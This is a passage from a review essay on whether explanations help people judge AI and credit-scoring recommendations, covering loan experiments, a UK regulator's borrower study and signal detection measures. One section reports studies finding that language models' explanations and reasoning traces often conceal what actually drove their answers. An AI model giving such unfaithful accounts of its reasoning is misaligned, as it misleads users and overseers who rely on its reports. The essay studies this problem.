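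This design isolates the effect of the explanation, because both groups saw the same predictions. The model was right about 69.8% of the borrowers, and participants knew that it used only the ten characteristics on their screen.

People overrode 22.6% of the predictions without explanations and 27.8% with them (p < .001). Bauer and colleagues write in one sentence that explanations made people more likely to "rubberstamp" a prediction, but these figures and the rest of their discussion show the opposite. Trust did not change. They measured it by paying participants for accurate guesses of how often the model had been right. The average guess was 71.8% without explanations and 70.6% with them, both close to the model's actual accuracy.

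Bauer and colleagues suggest that explanations can reduce over-reliance by shifting people's attention from the prediction to the facts behind it. The override rates alone do not show that decisions improved. The extra overrides would raise accuracy only if more than half of them fell on wrong predictions, and only about 30% of the predictions were wrong. If people had overridden the model at random, they would have been right about 61% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, compared with 69.8% if they had always followed it. Participants probably did better than chance, but they would have needed good judgement about borrowers for the extra overrides to raise accuracy.

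The explanations did change which facts people used. The bars showed competitiveness as the strongest influence on the prediction, followed by patience and gender. People who saw the bars gave these characteristics more weight than people who saw only the prediction, and gave less weight to agreeableness, which the bars showed as unimportant. Each standard deviation of competitiveness changed the chance of investing by 7.9 percentage points more among people who saw the bars than among those who saw only the prediction.

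Some of these changes lasted into the final round, when people no longer had the model. Those who had seen the explanations still gave more weight to competitiveness, patience and gender than they had at the start. The explanations had made them less willing to lend to men, because the model counted being male as evidence against repayment. But their reliance on agreeableness returned to its original high level.

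Bauer and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, arguing that people kept the lessons that matched their existing beliefs and dropped the one that did not. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the weights changed. If confirmation bias were the cause, people who initially considered agreeableness most important should have resisted the explanation most, but their difference from the others was not statistically significant. In the supplement to the published version, *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, the researchers also write that they chose characteristics about which participants would not hold strong beliefs, which fits poorly with an account based on strong beliefs about agreeableness.

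The lasting changes appeared mainly among people who guessed that the model was right at least 75% of the time. Those guesses were too high on average, so the people who learned most from the explanations tended to overrate the model. This kind of learning might help a bank teach new staff what a good model has found in its data. But if the model has picked up a prejudice, staff could keep applying that prejudice after the bank has withdrawn the model.

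### Explaining a biased model

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people correct a biased model. Participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loans came from Prosper, a lending website. The researchers added an invented gender for each applicant and made women less likely to repay in the data. The models they trained on these data favoured men.

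Some participants saw a model that used gender directly, while others saw one that used the applicant's university. Several of the universities were women's colleges, so the second model could disadvantage women without any record of gender. A fact that stands in for another is called a *proxy*. In the real world, postcodes can be a proxy for race.

Goyal and colleagues analysed the decisions of 350 people, 206 with explanations and 144 without. The models were about 65% accurate on average. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The ratio of these rates, about 0.67, is well below the four-fifths level that US anti-discrimination law treats as evidence of harm. The explanations were bar charts showing how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant. They came directly from the weights in a simple model rather than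 from an approximation such as LIME.

People who saw explanations were better at recognising that the model was unfair when it used gender directly, but the explanations made no difference to their perception of fairness when it used university as a proxy for gender. Seeing a bar beside the name of a women's college evidently did not lead them to think about gender.

Yet the explanations made decisions less fair with both models. People who saw them predicted repayment for fewer women than people who saw only the prediction. When the model used gender directly, people who saw explanations were more likely to call it unfair, but they still predicted repayment for fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people justify the model's unfair predictions instead of challenging them.

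Explanations also made decisions more accurate with both models, relative to the accuracy of the model alone. This is the clearest gain in accuracy from explanations among the loan experiments, because the comparison group also saw predictions. The gain is doubtful, though, because the researchers estimated the right answers from the original loan records and the invented link between gender and repayment. Being more pessimistic about women raises measured accuracy in those data, so some of the gain may come from people copying the prejudice that the researchers had built in. The gain might disappear with real loans where women repay as reliably as men.

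The models also used nine facts about each loan that participants could not see. Participants therefore had good reason to follow the models, and an explanation may have made them more inclined to do so. In the first dispatch experiments, by contrast, the operator had information that the agent lacked.

Before a second round of ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model's predictions had failed the four-fifths test. Some participants with the university model also saw a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. Among participants who were not given explanations, neither warning made decisions significantly fairer, although those who saw the chart became more aware of the unfairness.

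The warnings worked better when combined with explanations. When the model used applicants' university, people who received both recognised the unfairness more often and made fairer decisions, because they predicted repayment for more women. When the model used gender directly, they also predicted repayment for more women, but the ratio between women and men did not improve significantly. They accepted more applicants who would repay and more who would not, so their accuracy did not change significantly.

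It makes sense that the warning and the bars would complement each other, because the warning alerted people to a problem and the bars showed which applicants it affected. However, every participant received the warning about bias before the second round. Because there was no unwarned group for comparison, some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from a wish to please researchers who had just raised the subject of fairness. A real lender would also need to know its applicants' gender to calculate the ratio in the warning. The Prosper records did not include gender, because US law does not allow lenders to consider it in loan decisions.

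## What happens when working lenders and borrowers see how a credit model decides?

Loan officers handle many more cases than the participants in those lending experiments, answer for their losses and sometimes have information about a borrower that is not in the model's data. Experiments on lenders at work should therefore better show whether explanations would help a bank. Such experiments are rare, though, and have often varied something other than the explanation, such as how far lenders may depart from the model's advice.

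### One field experiment with two write-ups

The ASU News article about loan officers is an interview with Tian Lu, who co-wrote *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a paper in the journal *Management Science*. The article and the paper describe the same field experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence.

In the experiment, human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together under four conditions. The evaluators had either limited or rich information, and they either saw or did not see the algorithm's rationale, which listed the factors it had treated as important. This design tests transparency, but the article's introduction obscures that by reporting that officers did better when "encouraged" to question the AI. When the interviewer asked how the team had encouraged disagreement, Lu answered that they had varied whether evaluators could see the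 explanation, so the result is not evidence that a bank should tell its staff to be more sceptical.

Wang and colleagues found that people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. According to the journal editors' summary in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, this was true in all four conditions. The evaluators therefore improved on the algorithm even when they could not see its reasons.

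Lu told ASU News that seeing the algorithm's rationale made people's overrides more selective and more effective, without substantially increasing how often they overrode it. The teams wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers, with no significant rise in approvals of people who later defaulted. Lu does not give the size of these effects or mention profit, so a bank could not tell from the interview whether explanations would be worth their cost.

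The evaluators made their best overrides when the algorithm's decision seemed to conflict with the factors it highlighted. Suppose a model rejects Anna, the invented applicant from the laboratory examples, although most of the factors it highlights count in her favour. An evaluator can see that something is wrong without knowing more about Anna than the model does. This partly solves a problem in the laboratory studies, whose participants usually had no independent way to judge the model's reasons.

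Evaluators made worse decisions when they disagreed with the algorithm too often. For example, suppose the algorithm is right about 900 of 1,000 applications. If evaluators override 50 of its recommendations and 35 of those were wrong, they fix 35 errors and introduce 15, which raises the number of correct decisions to 920. If they override 200, of which 60 were wrong, they fix more errors but introduce 140, and the number falls to 820.

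*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a very similar field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators given only extensive information or only explanations did no better than the machine. Those given both significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone. Their predictions also became more accurate, and the gap between men and women shrank. Lu and Zhang think the combination prompted evaluators to connect new facts with others they had overlooked, which helped them correct the machine's mistakes.

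The two papers share authors and much of their design, and may also share data, so the second is not clearly a replication. Their results also differ, which might be because they measured different outcomes. One found that people added value in all four conditions, while the other found this only when people had both rich information and explanations. The microloan result fits the first dispatch experiments, where the agent's reasons helped people who had other information to compare them with.

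### Permission to override the model

Two studies that often come up in discussions of AI lending are about giving people the power to override a model, so they don't test the effect of showing people its reasoning. A lender can have full authority to change a score without knowing how the model produced it, or can see all the model's reasons but have no authority to act on them.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with Credit2B, a company that scores the creditworthiness of businesses. Its clients are suppliers that lend to their customers by letting them pay later. A neural network gives each customer a score from 0 to 100, and the system turns this into a recommended credit line. On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders a slider to raise or lower that line. It told them by email and in a webinar to use the slider if they had private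 information about a customer. The other lenders kept the old screen.

The slider mainly relaxed a bureaucratic constraint. Many of the lenders needed a Credit2B report to get a loan approved, and some needed a manager's permission to depart from it. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report but did not show lenders any more about how the neural network had reached its recommendation.

Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended credit lines by 18% more than the others did. They moved credit between customers without lending more in total, typically making many small cuts and fewer large increases. Over the next two months, the share of credit that fell overdue dropped by 13% more in their portfolios than in the other lenders'. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, which the model probably had the least information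 about. The lenders' judgement made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

When many suppliers were competing for a customer, lenders with the slider had worse payment performance than those without it. They may have accepted the risk deliberately, because their total sales orders grew by 68% more. Costello and colleagues did not measure whether the extra sales were worth the extra risk, and two months is a short time to judge a loan portfolio.

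The second study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), uses the records of a company in China's Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to approve each application and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 and estimated what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms. The study did not test discretion or explanation experimentally.

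| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' profit was about 9% higher, but they approved 27% more credit. Calculated roughly from these averages, they earned 8.1 yuan per 100 yuan of credit, compared with 9.5 for the AI. The profit comparison also assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's smaller loans, so it excludes any reduction in defaults from lending less. The officers' advantage is therefore less certain than it appears from the profit figures. Even by those figures, their changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans.

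Officers added more value when their notes contained information that is hard to put in a database, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, or worked at peak hours or around public holidays. Most of these differences amounted to less than one yuan per 100 yuan lent. The study also found that officers did worse on loans where they appeared to resist the AI's advice, though one officer insisted that "we have better judgement than the model".

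Actual defaults were too rare for the researchers to test whether the officers prevented any. The effect on approvals is also unknown, because privacy rules stop the company from keeping records of rejected applicants. The company did not give some officers an explanation and withhold it from others, so the study cannot isolate the effect of seeing the AI's reasons.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports another experiment, which compared car loans underwritten by people with loans underwritten by an algorithm alone. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. This result supports automating some lending decisions, but it is not evidence about how much a screen should show a loan officer who makes the final decision.

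### A bank trial still without results

A larger trial in a commercial bank could add evidence, though probably not on explanations. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) is a registered plan to follow 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications. Half the officers get one of two versions of an AI assistant trained on the bank's past loans, and the other half work without it. The main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans.

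The officers were due to use the assistant until 30 September 2026, but the trial runs until 30 September 2027. The public registry entry lists it as ongoing, with no results, and does not describe how the two versions of the assistant differ. Unless one version shows more of its reasoning, the trial will measure only the value of having AI advice.

### Would a lender do better with less information?

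Even the detail of a prediction can hinder decisions. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reports an experiment with 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and processors. The participants reviewed simplified versions of real applications rather than live ones, and earned ten cents for each correct decision. Some had no AI help, some saw the model's full risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

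The specialists decided most accurately when the screen showed only whether the score was above 50%. Specialists who saw this simpler signal were right six percentage points more often than those with no AI, and four points more often than those with the full score, even though the full score contains the same information and more. They also took about 7% less time than those with the full score.

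Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to the way people misuse scores. A specialist ought to approve an applicant with a score of 55%, but a specialist who gives the model too little weight may think the score is too close to call and refuse. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the specialist cannot tell this applicant from one with a score of 90%, and is more likely to approve both. The simpler signal therefore helps most where people would otherwise wrongly override the model.

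The experiment suited this approach because the specialists had no useful information that the model lacked. By contrast, an officer who knows that an applicant has just lost a job would want to know whether the score was 55% or 90%. The experiment varied how detailed the prediction was, not the reasons given for it, so it does not contradict the finding that showing reasons made overrides more selective.

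Lenders may also avoid explanations available to them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acting as loan officers sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment and the explanations might reveal discrimination.

### Can borrowers spot the mistake?

Borrowers do not make the lending decision, but they need explanations so that they can notice when something is wrong and challenge it. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested whether explanations help, in a study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with 8,860 UK adults recruited online.

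Participants imagined that they were the applicant in five credit applications. For each one, they saw the applicant's profile, the outcome and an explanation, and then accepted or challenged the decision. They knew that the algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for right answers. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four types of explanation:

- The *data list* gave all the facts available to the algorithm, where they came from and the average for past applicants. It did not explain how the algorithm used them.
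- The *key factors* explanation gave only the facts the algorithm had used, with their importance and whether each helped or hurt the application.
- The *combined* explanation gave the key factors together with their sources and averages.
- The *combined explanation with rule* added the exact rule behind the decision, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

Two of the five decisions were right, and more than 90% of participants accepted them whichever explanation they saw. The other three were wrongful rejections. In the first, the algorithm used incorrect data. It recorded a debt-collection account, but the applicant's profile showed none. In the second, it relied entirely on debt-collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it failed to consider other relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

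| | Data list | Key factors | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the incorrect data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the reliance on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Right about all five decisions, on average | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
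| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

The explanations that revealed more about the algorithm's logic made people slightly better at noticing incorrect data and much worse at noticing bad logic. The last two columns give the clearest evidence, because their explanations differed only in whether they included the rule. Adding the rule reduced challenges to all three errors, by 2, 12 and 5 percentage points.

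In the three groups that saw the key factors, 83% to 85% of people could later identify the most important one, compared with 67% of those given the data list. Although people who saw the key factors understood this part of the algorithm better, they were less likely to challenge the algorithm when it was flawed.

Belton and colleagues suggest that a person who sees the model's logic may check whether the lender followed it instead of asking whether it makes sense. An applicant with a debt-collection account who reads that the algorithm rejects people with such accounts may conclude that the decision was correct. Incorrect data are easier to catch with this kind of check because they do not match the profile. They also think that incorrect data may stand out more when the explanation lists fewer facts. They stress that they did not design the experiment to test either idea.

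Every group received an explanation, so the experiment ranks four explanations but cannot show whether any is better than none. The researchers also based the right answers on their own simplified model of who would miss a payment. A participant who accepted the rejection of someone with a high income and a history of debt collection may have had a reasonable view of what a cautious lender should do.

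The scores also depend on the mix of cases. Three of the four rejections were wrong, so a participant who challenged every rejection and accepted the one approval would have scored 80%, which is higher than three of the four groups scored. Real lenders presumably make mistakes less often, so overall scores might hardly differ between explanations. But showing the rule could still harm people who were wrongly rejected. Averaged over the three errors in the experiment, 73% of people who saw only the data list challenged the decision, compared with 61% of those who also saw the rule.

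### Why a satisfaction survey would mislead

Participants who saw the data list were the most accurate, but they were also the least likely to find the information sufficient and the least confident about challenging a wrong decision. A lender relying on those opinions would have dropped the data list. More than 90% of people in every group called the information important and helpful, so asking about importance or helpfulness would barely have distinguished the best explanation from the worst.

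Belton and colleagues therefore recommend measuring what people do with an explanation as well as what they say about it. Their results compare groups, so they do not show that the most confident individuals were the least accurate. But a lender choosing between explanations also compares groups, and in this study it would have chosen the wrong explanation if it had relied on people's confidence.

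The FCA has no specific rule about explaining AI, but its Consumer Duty requires firms to give customers the information they need and, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes. A useful test for a credit explanation would include some wrong decisions and count how many of them customers challenge.

### What EU lenders must explain

Three EU laws give borrowers a right to information about automated credit decisions (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining Explainability*). The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a scoring company cannot use trade secrecy as an absolute defence. Under the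 new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own view and request a review of the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of the decision. This right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so the date may have changed.

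In the Court's case, an Austrian woman was refused a mobile phone contract because of a poor credit score, although she later received a score that indicated very good credit standing. An explanation would help someone in her position if it revealed a false record. The FCA experiment suggests that explaining the rule could make her less likely to object if the record were accurate but the model gave it too much weight. The directive's right to a review may protect such borrowers better, because they can ask for one without first identifying the model's mistake.

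## Why can trust rise without better decisions?

In the FCA experiment, people who saw the algorithm's exact rule were the most likely to find the information sufficient and the least likely to challenge bad logic. An explanation can help people tell right advice from wrong, or it can make them more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong. Either effect can raise trust, but only the first reliably improves decisions.

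### Judging better or accepting more

Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It assumes that each recommendation leaves the operator with an impression of how sound it is. Correct recommendations seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sound and some correct ones seem doubtful, so the impressions overlap. The operator accepts any recommendation that seems sound enough, and the *acceptance threshold* is how sound it has to seem.

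*Sensitivity* (d′) is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make on the operator. When d′ is zero, the operator accepts right and wrong advice equally often, wherever the threshold for acceptance lies. *Bias* (c) is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the same two measures for studying people whose job is to catch an AI system's errors. It extends the method to unfair outputs, which requires choosing a standard of fairness before counting the errors.

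Suppose an agent is right in five cases out of eight, as in the first dispatch experiments, and makes 800 recommendations. Operators choose between two plans, so rejecting a wrong plan means choosing the right one. The designer then adds an explanation to the screen.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 500) | 400 (80%) | 450 (90%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 300) | 120 (40%) | 171 (57%) |
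| All advice accepted | 65% | about 78% |
| Right decisions (out of 800) | 580 (72.5%) | 579 (72.4%) |
| d′ | about 1.1 | about 1.1 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.73 |

The operators accept 50 more right recommendations and 51 more wrong ones. They would probably report more trust in the agent, and their logged acceptances would clearly rise, but they are no better at spotting its errors. For this agent, the best value of c is ln(3/5)/1.1, or about −0.46. The operators started above that value, which made them too cautious, and ended about as far below it, which made them too ready to accept. If accepting a bad plan does more harm than rejecting a good one, the explanation has made the results worse.

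If the explanation instead raises acceptance of right advice to 90% and lowers acceptance of wrong advice to 30%, total acceptance rises only from 65% to 67.5%, but right decisions rise to 82.5% and d′ to about 1.8. A designer who looked only at total acceptance would therefore prefer the useless explanation to the good one. The first American dispatch experiment resembles the good case. Its average acceptance rates imply that d′ rose from about 0.8 with the plan alone to 2.1 with the full display, while total acceptance barely changed.

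Lowering the threshold can still help people who are too reluctant to take advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

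Those rates imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a high threshold for switching. By a rough calculation, people chose correctly in about 51% of the disagreements, but would have been right in about 62% if they had switched every time. An explanation that only made them switch more often would have improved their decisions.

Four of the datasets also included versions with explanations, 16 in all, covering another 50,000 decisions. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in how explanations affected sensitivity or people's readiness to take advice, though explanations might be expected to increase both. The 16 versions differed in what they showed people. Some gave an explanation without the AI's prediction, and one added only a statement of the model's accuracy.

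Berger and colleagues favour having a person and the AI decide independently, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree, so that no one has to judge the AI's advice. In simulations based on the recorded decisions, this procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, and beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

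### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

Trust questionnaires can miss a change in either sensitivity or the threshold. In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), 380 people made pricing decisions with AI recommendations. Some saw which facts had most influenced the recommendation, some saw what would have changed it, and others saw no explanation. Trust scores did not differ between the groups.

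The questionnaire showed no effect from the explanations, but they did increase reliance on the AI for some decisions only. Reliance was measured by how far people moved their own estimate towards the AI's. It depended more on whether people were raising or lowering a price than on the explanation.

Transparency can also lower trust. In *Transparency and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner, 2020), people classified texts with help from a machine-learning tool and trusted it less when they received more information about its predictions. Lower trust improves decisions if it leads people to reject the tool's mistakes, but harms them if people reject its correct predictions. A fall in trust, like a rise, therefore doesn't show whether decisions improved.

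Why people trust a system may matter more than how much they trust it. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues in which 32 people worked with a simulated drone swarm. Trust based on the swarm's reliability and trust based on its transparency were both associated with high reliance and faster responses. But people rejected fewer of the swarm's wrong recommendations when they had more reliability-based trust, and more of them when they had more transparency-based trust.

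Eloy and colleagues write that transparency-based trust increased correct rejections. But the result is a correlation, so people who understood the display well may have both trusted it more and caught more errors. Either way, a single trust score would combine one kind of trust that correlated with catching errors and another that correlated with missing them.

### When an explanation can improve judgement

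*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. The AI states whether a route to the exit exists and draws it. Finding a route may take minutes, but checking that the drawn route crosses no walls takes seconds. A person who checks can do better than either the AI or the person would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. The check is incomplete, though, because a drawn route that crosses a wall does not prove that no route exists.

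Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation let the person verify the AI's recommendation, the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. The team did not do better in 21 of the other 24 tasks. It did in the remaining three, but there the AI's recommendation and confidence score were enough to produce the gain. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which made it easier to fit their theory to the results.

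Few explanations let people check an answer as conclusively as a route drawn through a maze does. The walls are on the screen, so a person can see whether the route works without any private knowledge. To judge the reasons given by a loan model or the first dispatch agent, people usually needed information that the system lacked, such as the students' field messages.

Checking must also take less effort than deciding alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with 731 people in five maze studies. They treat reading an explanation as a choice in which people weigh the effort and reward of engaging with the task against those of relying on the AI. Over-reliance changed with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. It may therefore result from this choice rather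 than from an unavoidable human bias. This also suggests that an explanation could work well in one job and fail in another where the same check takes longer or matters less to the person doing it.

Making a check easy does not guarantee that people will do it. Pilots who saw the landing planner's success probability opened fewer of the sources behind it, and convoy operators became complacent again when the agent also showed how old its report was.

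### An explanation that is itself an output

The landing planner's reasons came from its own risk calculation, and LIME builds its explanations by testing the credit model's predictions. A language model instead generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its answer, so the explanation may give good reasons for the answer without describing how the model reached it.

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Users may see a *reasoning trace* (the text a model generates before its answer), a summary of that trace, or a justification written after the answer. All three can read like a person's reasoning, but any of them may be unfaithful.

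*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites several experiments on this problem. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons.

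In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to the questions they gave models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Users may be unable to tell when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw explanations in isolation rated unfaithful ones as just as trustworthy as genuine ones.

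Explanations can raise people's confidence in their predictions of a model much more than the accuracy of those predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do next, as they should if they reveal how it works. In the study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions with and without its explanations. With the explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

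Faithfulness is less important for judging a single answer. Fok and Weld call it "largely irrelevant" there, because a maze route is just as easy to check whether or not the AI used it to reach its verdict. Similarly, a sound calculation supports an answer even if the model got there another way. But a bank that wants to know whether a model is using a proxy for gender needs a faithful explanation, since a plausible substitute could hide the proxy.

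### How persuasive are wrong answers?

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant, "Theta", and half of the answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and every participant saw every combination. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

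| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without an explanation or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly.

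Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Acceptance rose more for right answers, which produced the overall gain of about three percentage points. When the answer was wrong, explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%, although such a question might have exposed the error.

Some explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because readers can check for a contradiction without expert knowledge. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations,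 and those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

Palod and colleagues tested harder material, giving high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with answers from DeepSeek R1. Each of the 125 participants saw one of five displays and judged eight answers, four of them wrong. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

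| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 83.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 56.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 72.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was slightly higher than with two-sided arguments. These figures do not support the contrast in the abstract, which describes reasoning traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative" and reports that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

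Each percentage is also based on only about 100 judgements. Even if the judgements were independent, differences of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Participants accepted wrong answers least often when shown two-sided arguments, which is some reason to try them, but the experiment does not establish which display is best.

When people said that a trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time but were right in only 56% of those judgements. When they found the trace unhelpful, they judged the answer correct 36% of the time and were right in 67%. A confusing trace may be a useful warning. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings would have chosen the one-sided argument, the format with which people accepted wrong answers most often.

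*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people respond to flawed chains of reasoning. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and they often missed the flaw and still reported high trust. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a related finding that highlighted reasoning helped people recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive.

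The length of an explanation can also persuade people. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra text did not make it more accurate. Developers have an incentive to supply that text. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer detailed explanations and that developers often train models on people's preferences.

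### Do sources and expressed uncertainty work better?

In the experiment with Theta, sources were the only addition that lowered acceptance of wrong answers, by ten percentage points when they appeared without an explanation. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link, compared with 24% if they had links but didn't open any. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

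The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when Theta was wrong, because the researchers had prompted a model to defend the wrong answer. A reader who opened a link could therefore find the contradiction. In ordinary use, a model may be wrong because its source is wrong, and then opening the link would only confirm the mistake. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support an answer.

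*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways to help people verify answers that an AI had extracted from documents. People worked faster with either retrieved passages or generated explanations than with the document alone. But the explanations also made them rely on the AI more, so they caught fewer wrong answers. Passages were a good compromise between speed and accuracy for simple checks, though the whole document might still be better for complex ones. With a passage, readers judge the evidence for themselves instead of receiving an interpretation of it.

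Expressed uncertainty has less consistent effects. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 208 people saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Their confidence in their own decisions averaged 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively, and neither confidence nor self-rated reliance differed measurably between conditions. People were more confident when the AI was more certain, so they did notice its certainty.

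*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which expressing a medium level of uncertainty increased trust in a model. More encouragingly, Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence.

That works only if the AI's confidence is informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses signal detection theory to show that a less accurate AI can lead to better joint decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. In effect, the AI then supplies some of the sensitivity that the person lacks. This result comes from a mathematical model of decision-making, and the experiments with people show that they can easily misread or ignore a confidence score.

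### The case for explanations

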